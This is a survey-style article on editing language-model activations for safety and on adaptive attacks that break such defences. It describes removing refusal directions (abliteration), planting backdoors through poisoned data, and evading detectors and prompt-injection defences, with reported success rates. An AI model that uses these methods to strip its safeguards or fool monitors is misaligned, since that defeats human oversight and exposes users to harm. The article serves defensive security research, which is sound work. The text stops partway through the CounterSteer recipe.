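# Representation-Level Safety Fixes and Certified Guarantees Against Adaptive Attackers

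## How internal fixes work and what an informed attacker can do

Representation-level fixes are safety measures that edit a language model's weights or activations, rather than its prompts or output. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input.

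Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around the models, but people keep finding wordings that get past both. An internal edit is appealing because it acts on the computation behind the behaviour, whatever wording triggers it. Some of these fixes add or remove a single vector while the model runs. Others retrain the model. Circuit breakers divert the internal states that lead to harmful output, and unlearning by misdirection scrambles the activations that hazardous subjects produce.

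### The residual stream and its directions

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate. Each token is first represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. Every layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, so whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. The list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

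Each layer writes to the stream twice. Its attention part brings in information from other token positions, and its MLP part (a small network inside the layer) then processes each position separately. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write this as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} z^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} + W^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell} z^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell},$$

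where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, each $z$ is an intermediate result and each $W$ is a matrix of weights that turns this result into a vector of the stream's size.

A direction is a unit vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. One runs the model on two groups of inputs that differ in the concept, averages the activations of each group at a chosen layer, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

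$$r = \frac{\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}}{\lVert \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \rVert}.$$

The best-known case is refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model it found one direction such that removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

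The meaning of the direction depends on which two groups of prompts are compared. For instance, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse, which is slightly different from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Later work also suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds, such as refusing for safety or because the request is underspecified, and finds a distinct direction for each. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence from 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

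### Steering and projection

Given a direction, there are two basic edits. Steering adds a fixed multiple of a vector $v$ to the activation, and a negative multiple subtracts it:

$$h' = h + a\,v.$$

Projection, or directional ablation, measures how much of the activation lies along a unit vector $r$ and removes exactly that much:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

Suppose the stream had only three dimensions, and the average activation was (4, 5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so $r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new activation $h$ = (2, 1, 3) has a component along $r$ of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Steering with $v = r$ and $a$ = 5 gives (5, 5, 3), whose component along $r$ is 7. Projection gives (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose component is 0.

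Steering with $a$ = −2 would have given the same answer here, but only because the component along $r$ was 2. If the starting activation is (5, 5, 3), projection again yields (0.8, −0.6, 3), while steering with $a$ = −2 yields (3.8, 3.4, 3) and leaves a component of 5. Steering preserves the differences between activations because it shifts them all by the same amount, whereas projection erases any difference along $r$.

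An attacker can cancel a steering edit of −2 with an input that raises the component by 2 beforehand. No input can cancel the projection this way, because the edit removes the component whatever its size, so the attacker has to produce the unwanted behaviour through the remaining dimensions.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, Microsoft Azure, 2026) uses steering to protect AI agents, which are models that call tools and read web pages or emails on a user's behalf. It fits a difference-in-means direction from pairs of episodes in which the model did or did not obey an instruction planted in such material. It then subtracts a fixed multiple of that direction from every token of tool output at a few layers, and rescales the result to its original length. The edit runs all the time, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool, but it somewhat reduces performance on the user's benign tasks.

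### Building a projection into the weights

Projection need not happen while the model runs. Since the stream is a sum of what the embedding table and the layers write to it, one can change each of the matrices that do the writing:

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W.$$

The columns of $W$ are the vectors that the matrix can add to the stream, and the formula applies the projection to each column. With the same $r$ as before, a column (1, 2, 0) has a component of 2.2 along $r$ and becomes (−0.32, 0.24, 0), which has none. The same holds for every column because $r$ has length one, so $r^{\top}W' = r^{\top}W - (r^{\top}r)\,r^{\top}W = 0$. If every matrix that writes to the stream is edited this way, along with any constant terms, the stream never acquires a component along $r$. The edited weights are an ordinary set of weights that anyone can save and share, and they need no extra code at run time.

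Kim and colleagues use this to defend against backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants through poisoned training examples and later sets off with a trigger phrase. Simply projecting out the backdoor direction made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with the ones that control refusal. They therefore remove only the part of it that is perpendicular to a four-dimensional space of refusal directions, and then correct the drift that builds up from layer to layer. They report the lowest average attack success among the defences they compared, and 0% on attacks that make the model insert malicious code. The method requires the defender to know the trigger in advance.

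Attackers can apply the same operation to the refusal direction, which produces a model that no longer refuses. Hobbyists call this abliteration. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the edit took minutes on consumer hardware, and versions with refusal removed appeared within days of release for essentially every popular open model.

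### Two kinds of attack, and how to count success

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer forbade, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads that material for the user, who is the victim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections hurt a particular person, for example by sending out private files.

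For both, the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the unwanted behaviour. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, argue that this rate means little unless it is reported with the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge that decides what counts as success. When they gave the judge a different description of the behaviour to look for, the measured rate changed although the outputs were identical. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) counts partly harmful replies as successes, so a study that counted only fully harmful ones would report a lower rate for the same replies.

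A low attack success rate can also come from a model that has become useless. Hong and colleagues found that some attacks failed because the model could not carry out the disguised request. Russinovich's evaluation of CounterSteer fails any defended model that reaches a rate of zero by ceasing to act.

The risk implied by an attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

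### The ladder of access

An attacker's options depend on what the attacker can see and change. This table lists levels of access in rough order from least to most, and each level usually includes the powers of those above it.

| Access | What it allows | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending prompts and reading replies | Yes | Yes |
| Text with output scores | Seeing how probable the model makes possible next tokens | Where the provider exposes them | Yes |
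| Gradients | Computing how a small change to the input would change the output | Not on the model itself | Yes |
| Input embeddings | Feeding in arbitrary vectors instead of the embeddings of real tokens | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on chosen examples | Only through a provider's own service | Yes |
| Weight editing | Changing or deleting any part of the model | No | Yes |

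Researchers call access through text alone black-box access, and full access to weights, activations and gradients white-box access. Access to output scores falls between the two. Even a few scores can let a user work out others. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface at the time gave the score of the most likely token and let users raise the odds of any other token. A user could calculate a token's original score by finding how large a boost it needed to become the most likely.

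Gradients let an attacker search for a prompt systematically instead of guessing. A hosted model does not supply them, but an attacker can run the search on an open model and try the resulting prompt on the hosted one. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) recounts that prompts found this way have transferred to models the researchers could reach only through text. An attacker who controls the embeddings can do more, because text can supply only the vectors in the model's vocabulary, while this attacker can also use any point between them. Embedding attacks are therefore a severe test of what the network can still do, though nobody can carry one out by typing.

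In the last two steps, the attacker changes the model itself. Studies that Russinovich reviews in *Fool's Gold* found that a handful of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that harmless ones sometimes do too. A steering edit that runs alongside the weights offers no protection here, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the edit out. Only a change to the weights themselves stays with the downloaded model, and its protection depends on how much effort it takes to reverse.

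Access to a model's weights does not give an attacker full access to every system that uses the model, however. If a company runs an agent on an open model, an outsider can study a copy, compute its gradients and test attacks on it, but can only attack the agent itself by placing text where it will read it. Fine-tuning the copy does not change the company's agent, and Russinovich points out in *CounterSteer* that open weights give no access to the agent's tools or credentials. In a jailbreak of an open model, the target is the attacker's own copy, so the whole ladder applies.

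### Why the attacker knows the design

Security analysis assumes that the attacker knows how a defence works. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who set out six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One of them, as translated in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", so security should rest on the key alone. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because designs leak, staff leave, and products fall into the wrong hands, and a stolen design may take years to replace, while a key takes only a moment.

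*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a secret if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers at each use meet both conditions. A direction in an open model is a poor secret, because anyone with the weights and a similar set of prompts can compute the two averages and subtract one from the other. Russinovich therefore assumes that attackers of CounterSteer know the method, and in the strongest test gives them the exact vector.

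An adaptive attacker uses such knowledge to design an attack against the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has ample computing power, arguing that a defence which can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors only increases the resources an attack needs. This standard is demanding for a company that wants to deter casual misuse, but sensible for judging a claim that a defence is secure.

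### Tests and certificates

A claim of security can rest on tests or on a proof. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that a stated attacker could make. In an empirical evaluation, researchers try attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from $A$ and report that none, or only some share, succeeded. The result covers only the attacks they tried. A certificate is a proof that, under stated assumptions, no attack in $A$ succeeds, or that successes stay below a stated rate. This includes attacks that nobody has thought of.

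More testing narrows this gap less than one might expect. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An adaptive attacker looks for the fault instead of sampling at random.

JBShield, a defence that reads activations, flagged a prompt when two internal signals, one for toxic content and one for a jailbreak attempt, were both high. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for some attacks on Llama-3-8B. The defence relied on successful jailbreaks raising both signals. Derya and Sunar built an attack that kept the toxicity signal low, and it succeeded against the detector 46% of the time on average and 53% in the strongest setting. The original 0% was correct for the attacks tested, which did not include this one. Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield held the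 success rate of the best adaptive attack they could devise to 7%. That is better evidence, but it is also limited to the attacks tried.

A defence called erase-and-check shows how a certificate works. In its simplest form, it guards against attackers who append up to a fixed number of tokens, such as 20, to a harmful request. The defence deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and passes the full prompt and each shortened version to a safety filter. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt. However the attacker chose the added tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful. The certified radius, the largest change for which the guarantee holds, is 20 tokens in this example. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request in different words.

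A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage over $A$, and a certificate gives an upper bound. The usefulness of either result depends on which attacks $A$ includes. A broad test may cover threats that a narrow proof leaves out, and a proof about text inputs does not apply when the attacker can edit the model's weights.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to trust. Some think representation-level fixes repeat a long pattern of defences that look strong at publication and fail as soon as someone designs an attack for them. Others think some of these fixes hold up, because removing what the unwanted behaviour depends on leaves even an informed attacker with little to exploit. The strictest view is that only proofs should count, because a record of failed attacks can't rule out a later attack that succeeds.

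## The view that these fixes repeat a decade of broken defences

Sceptics of representation-level fixes argue from the record of earlier defences. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly designed attacks against individual published defences for neural networks and found that little of the reported protection remained. The first of these defences protected image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "ship" or "cat". An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong answer by using an adversarial example, a picture whose pixels have been changed too slightly for a person to notice. Nasr and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections are the same problem in a new setting, and that people who defend language models have overlooked the lessons of those earlier failures.

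### Detectors that caught only weak attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial examples from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its trained weights, and one who knew both. Six detectors did much worse than their developers believed even against the attacker who did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. Against the attacker who knew both the design and the weights, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

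Some of these detectors read a network's internal activations, as many defences for language models now do. One used a second network that took an inner layer's activations as input, and it caught 99% of the pictures that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack not designed to evade it, the detector caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner then searched for pictures that fooled both networks, and the detector failed completely. The attack had to change the pictures 34% more than before, but the changes were still invisible.

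Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose outermost pixels are almost always blank. Existing attacks happened to alter these pixels slightly, but a new attack could leave them unchanged. The difference did not exist on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

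### Why a failed search can look like security

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and calculates how each pixel affects it. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly to raise the loss, and repeats the process many times. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attack stalls, even though images that would fool the classifier still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this condition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and showed how common it was.

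Suppose a classifier's confidence in the right answer equals a quantity $x$ that the attacker controls, and a defence rounds that confidence to two decimals. The classifier reports 0.73 at both $x$ = 0.734 and $x$ = 0.7341, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. At $x$ = 0.634 it reports 0.63, so an attacker who takes a larger step can still estimate the slope. The rounding makes inputs that fool the classifier harder to find, but leaves the classifier just as vulnerable to them.

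Athalye and colleagues describe three ways this happens. A defence can shatter the gradient with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that a gradient calculated from one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it can pass the picture through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

Stochastic Activation Pruning switched off a network's internal units at random. Its developers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over several random draws, took many steps, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend used a generative model to make each picture more like ordinary ones before classification. Its developers had dismissed an end-to-end attack as impractical, but Athalye and colleagues succeeded by substituting a simple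 approximation for the difficult step when they calculated gradients.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that had no proofs of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

The study also lists signs that a search has failed. One is that an attack that uses gradients does no better than one without access to them. Another is that many small steps do no better than one large step. Random guessing finding adversarial examples that the gradient search misses is also a sign, as is a success rate that does not rise when the attacker is allowed to change the picture more, or that stays below 100% when there is no limit. Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient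 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake because the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise.

### The exception

The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The stronger version came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as

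$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change in $S$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In practice, the training program alternates between attacking the current network and training it on the resulting pictures. Each round therefore targets the weaknesses that remain, whereas the network would soon learn to resist a fixed set of attacks.

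The method also depends on the inner search working well. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that it ended at similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. This does not rule out a rare picture in $S$ with a much higher loss, but it is good evidence that the search was not getting stuck.

Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, when each colour value could change by about 3% of its range. Athalye and colleagues confirmed this with their own attacks, measuring 47%. The claim was modest, since an ordinary network classifies about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly. The protection also applied mainly to the kind of change used in training.

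Adversarial training loses most of its benefit when the attack used during training is weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it was reported to reach 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had obstructed the attack used during training, so the network never trained on strong adversarial examples.

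### Adaptive tests that fell short

After these results, developers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and found that every one gave substantially less protection than claimed. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

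One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, edits internal activations by keeping the largest in each layer and setting the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which activations are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide to the wider slope. The developers intended this effect, and they tested the defence against gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples made on separately trained copies of the network. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the slope by averaging over many points around each picture. Their attack cut the accuracy of the version combined with adversarial training from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the internal edit had destroyed protection that the training would otherwise have provided.

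Another defence, The Odds are Odd, relied on adversarial pictures reacting to random noise differently from natural ones. This was true of existing attacks, which produced pictures that the classifier labelled with either unusually high or unusually low confidence. Tramèr and colleagues made pictures whose output scores matched those of a natural picture from another category, which left no difference for the detector to measure.

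| Defence | What it did | Developers' figure | After an adaptive attack | Attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Moved pictures towards ordinary ones | 46% accuracy | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | Changed each picture's size and position at random | 32.8% accuracy | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Recoded colour values | 80% accuracy | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
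| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Kept only the largest activations | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| The Odds are Odd | Flagged unusual reactions to noise | 71.4% detection | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The attacks were usually simpler than those the developers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues add that the ideas behind the thirteen defences may still have merit, but that nobody had tested them well enough to tell. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences and found them hardly more resistant than the individual defences.

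### How to attack a defence adaptively

An adaptive attack targets an assumption that the defence depends on. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to text planted in the material the agent reads rather than to the user. This works only if a planted instruction has the same effect in both runs. An attacker who knows the design can look for instructions that take effect in only one run.

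The attacker then includes the assumption in the objective, the quantity that the search tries to improve. A poorly chosen objective can make a weak detector look fairly strong. One of the ten detectors of 2017 ran a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out that their objective was hard to optimize, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time.

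The same thing happened with JBShield. When Derya and Sunar aimed their attack only at the model's tendency to refuse, between 1% and 6% of the resulting prompts succeeded. The attack became effective only when they also accounted for the detector. The JBShield paper reports an adaptive test but does not describe its objective in detail, so readers cannot tell how closely the test targeted the defence.

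Next, the attacker searches for attacks that work against the complete defended system. Developers often attack an undefended copy instead and try the resulting attacks on the defended system, which is easier but a much weaker test. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks transferred from another model typically succeed less than half the time. Such a test therefore cannot disprove a claim that a defence stops half of all attacks.

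Evaluators have to increase the attack budget until more effort no longer raises the success rate. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each example by the best of several attacks. If one attack succeeds on half the prompts and another succeeds on the other half, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every prompt.

Finally, when an automated judge scores the attacks, someone has to check its verdicts, because the search may find replies that the judge marks as harmful but that are useless to an attacker. This error exaggerates the success of attacks and so favours the sceptics. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

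### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this approach to language models in October 2025. Each of their attacks repeats a loop of proposing candidate inputs, scoring them against the defended system, selecting the best, and using the results to propose better ones. They ran the loop in four ways. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text should help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains one language model to attack another, rewarding it for success. Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts. In the fourth, people write the attacks, and more than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

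The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on eleven of the twelve defences.

| Defence | Approach | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% success, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
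| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 96% to 98% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% success, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% success |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% success |
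| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case; the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76% success without knowledge of the design, 95% with it |

The twelfth, circuit breakers, retrains a model's internal representations, and it failed too. Most of the twelve had originally reported success rates near zero.

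The first of the paper's four lessons is that small, fixed sets of attacks are misleading. Developers often train on such attacks and hope the protection will extend to new ones, but attackers look for inputs unlike those in the training set. Many successful injections read like routine office instructions, so a filter could not block them without also blocking a lot of harmless text.

The second lesson is that automated attacks are useful but can't show that a defence is robust. The third is that people are still better attackers than automated methods. In a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants also beat all 40 challenges in the competition. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it pits one program against hundreds of people, but it suggests that a defence that survives automated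 attacks may still fail against many determined people. The fourth lesson is that automated judges are unreliable, because they are also models that an attacker can fool.

These results partly contradict Tramèr and colleagues' earlier view that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since general-purpose search and reinforcement learning defeated most of the twelve defences. But people still had to write a scoring function suited to each defence, and attacks on MELON succeeded much more often once the attacker knew how it worked.

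Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against using the percentages to rank them. The search attack on the detectors had access to their confidence scores, which an outsider often does not. They also accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. The findings still refute the claim that these defences stop nearly all attacks.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found the same weakness in other defences that stay fixed while the attacker learns. In its tests, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended agent, 97.9% with Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, and 93.4% with a defence called SafeHarbor. The two defences did better against a second attack, cutting its success rate from 50% to 39.9% and 35.2% respectively. The paper proposes a defence that keeps learning from the attacks it encounters.

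Another response is to stop relying on the model to resist. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, examine systems in which ordinary software checks each action against fixed rules. They note that developers had mostly tested these systems on fixed attacks too. In their own test, one such system, Progent, lowered attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test was small and used a weak model and one handwritten attack, so the result is encouraging but preliminary.

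### How far the record carries to internal edits

The four main studies cover 44 defences. Adaptive attacks defeated 42 of them at least partly, and the other two both used adversarial training. Selection bias does not easily explain this result. The 2017 study covered the first papers on its subject, and the 2018 study covered the relevant defences from one conference. The 2020 and 2025 studies chose their targets but aimed for variety.

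The count deserves less weight than it first seems to, for two reasons. Defences that share a design flaw are not independent trials, and Tramèr and colleagues found after choosing their thirteen that several failed in similar ways. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote all four studies, so the record partly reflects the skill of one unusually capable group of attackers. But other teams have reached similar results. Narisetty and colleagues describe separate work that broke StruQ and a related defence, SecAlign, with success rates of up to 85–95% on unseen prompts.

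A harder question is whether internal edits belong with the defences that failed. Most of the twelve from 2025 were prompts, filters or models fine-tuned on examples of attacks. An edit that always applies has no detector to evade, and it need not obfuscate gradients. The derivatives of the edited activation $h'$ with respect to the original $h$, for steering and for projection along $r$ respectively, are

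$$\frac{\partial h'}{\partial h} = I \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial h'}{\partial h} = I - r\,r^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both are exact and easy to compute. Steering leaves the local gradient unchanged, and projection removes only its component along $r$. An attacker can therefore calculate gradients through either edit without the special methods that Athalye and colleagues needed. If such a defence resists attack, obfuscation by the edit itself is not the reason.

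A search can also fail because text consists of separate tokens, whereas pixels vary almost continuously, and changing one word can have large and unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable for this reason. Even an undefended model can seem safer under a gradient attack than it is. This weakens the evidence for any language-model defence tested mainly with gradient attacks, including an internal edit with good gradients.

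One early defence that Carlini and Wagner tested was similar to a safety projection. It kept only the directions in which the pictures varied most, in the hope that attacks depended on the rest. On a simple network, keeping 25 of 784 directions meant that attacks needed changes nearly three times as large. On a convolutional network, the standard type for images, the projection gave no benefit because the attacker could work within the remaining directions. Designers of a safety projection instead choose the direction for its connection to the unwanted behaviour. The earlier result still applies if that behaviour can also arise through other directions.

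There are still few direct tests on language models. JBShield has a detector and a steering component, which adjusts the activations when JBShield finds either of its two signals. The attack by Derya and Sunar succeeded against the steering component up to 30.7% of the time. Since the steering depends on detection, this result fits the older pattern of attacks evading detectors and is weaker evidence about edits that are always on.

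*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking AdaSteer, another steering defence, with an attack that also steers the model. The paper argues that steering is in effect an adapter, a small addition to the network, so it can hardly protect better than fine-tuning when the attacker can steer too. The argument is convincing for models that people can download, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who can only place text where a hosted agent will read it.

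The best evidence against simply extrapolating from past broken defences is CounterSteer, the always-on edit for agents. When Russinovich gave the attacker the exact steering vector, gradient attacks succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes, although a separate search that reworded the injections succeeded in 3 of 18. Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield also held up fairly well, and their best attack on it took 13 times as much computing. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that its own defence, SENTINEL, which compares the intention of a prompt with that of the reply, resisted a white-box adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B, an older open model.

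In all three cases, the people who proposed the defence also designed the attacks. Nearly all of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had also passed adaptive tests by their own developers, so there is good reason to expect outside attackers to do better than the developers did in these first tests. The older failures came largely from hidden gradients, detectors that attackers could evade, and training on fixed attacks. An always-on edit need not have any of these faults, so it is uncertain how much better outside attackers will do.

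## The view that editing internal representations can hold up

Defenders of internal edits accept that past defences have been broken, but think this counts mainly against defences that depend on recognising attacks. An attacker can word a request in endless ways, and a filter has to recognise each of them. If every successful wording must produce the same few changes inside the model, a defence can act on those changes instead. It should then also stop attacks that nobody has written yet.

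### The argument from a bottleneck

Let $x$ be the whole input and $c(x)$ a small set of numbers that the model computes from it, such as the components of an activation along a few directions. Suppose the unwanted behaviour $B$ depends on the input only through those numbers:

$$B(x) = g(c(x)).$$

If the behaviour $B$ depends only on $c$, so that $B = g(c)$, an edit that holds $c$ at a safe value $c_0$ gives $B = g(c_0)$ for every input, however the attacker words it. The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is about whether $B$ depends only on $c$. If it also depends on something else, an attacker can use that instead. Steering also has to shift $c$ by more than the attacker can add.

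In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a bottleneck in prompt injection. They gave five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a role such as customer-service agent and tried to make them abandon it. Whenever a model did, they reran it and replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. If the model now resisted, that layer had a causal influence on the outcome.

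In Qwen3-4B, the main test model, a simple classifier could tell attacks from harmless questions at every layer with at least 80% accuracy. Replacing the activation made little difference in the first half of the network, but replacing it about two-thirds of the way through reversed around 90% of the outcomes. The effect also peaked late in the other models. Changing only eight of Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions still reversed 81% of the outcomes.

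The defenders' best evidence comes from disguised attacks, which hid the instruction in role-play or split it across sentences. These attacks produced different activations from direct attacks at every layer. Even so, the average activation from direct attacks that the model had resisted reversed 96.5% of the disguised attacks. An average from harmless questions reversed 42.1%, and random noise of the same size reversed none.

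But the reversal rate fell to about 12% on two public collections of attacks with more varied wording, although the influential layers were still late ones. The effect was also weaker in reasoning models and in agents, where the decision may be spread over many generated tokens. The study therefore supports a common late stage in simple cases, but not that one fixed edit will work everywhere. Acting on internal representations is also not enough to protect a model, since adaptive attackers have broken both circuit breakers and JBShield.

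### Why the edit should always be on

Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on the activations of the model's most influential layer. It caught all the attacks in five kinds of disguised text, such as words with digits in place of letters. An attacker with access to the detector's gradients lowered its detection rate from 100% to 48%, and the attacks still worked on the model. A detector reduces the activations to a yes-or-no decision, so the attacker only has to push a score below a threshold.

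CounterSteer avoids this by editing all tool output. Russinovich notes that the edit's fixed strength still sets a sensitivity threshold, and some mildly worded injections fall below it and succeed. A stronger edit would catch more of them, but it would also make the agent perform worse on harmless material.

### How CounterSteer finds its direction

Russinovich follows a five-step recipe for each model. The first is to build pairs of episodes in which an agent reads material containing a planted instruction. The instructions differ in tone, what they ask for and how much authority they claim, from none to an explicit claim to override earlier orders. The episodes also differ in whether the user has authorised the agent to follow instructions in the material. Comparing activations within groups that share the same underlying material keeps the material's topic from influencing the direction.

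The second step computes, at each layer, the difference in mean activations between episodes where the model followed the instruction and episodes where it resisted. The third step ranks the resulting candidates. A good candidate is similar when fitted on separate parts of the data, and it still distinguishes followed from resisted instructions at a level of claimed authority not used in the fitting.

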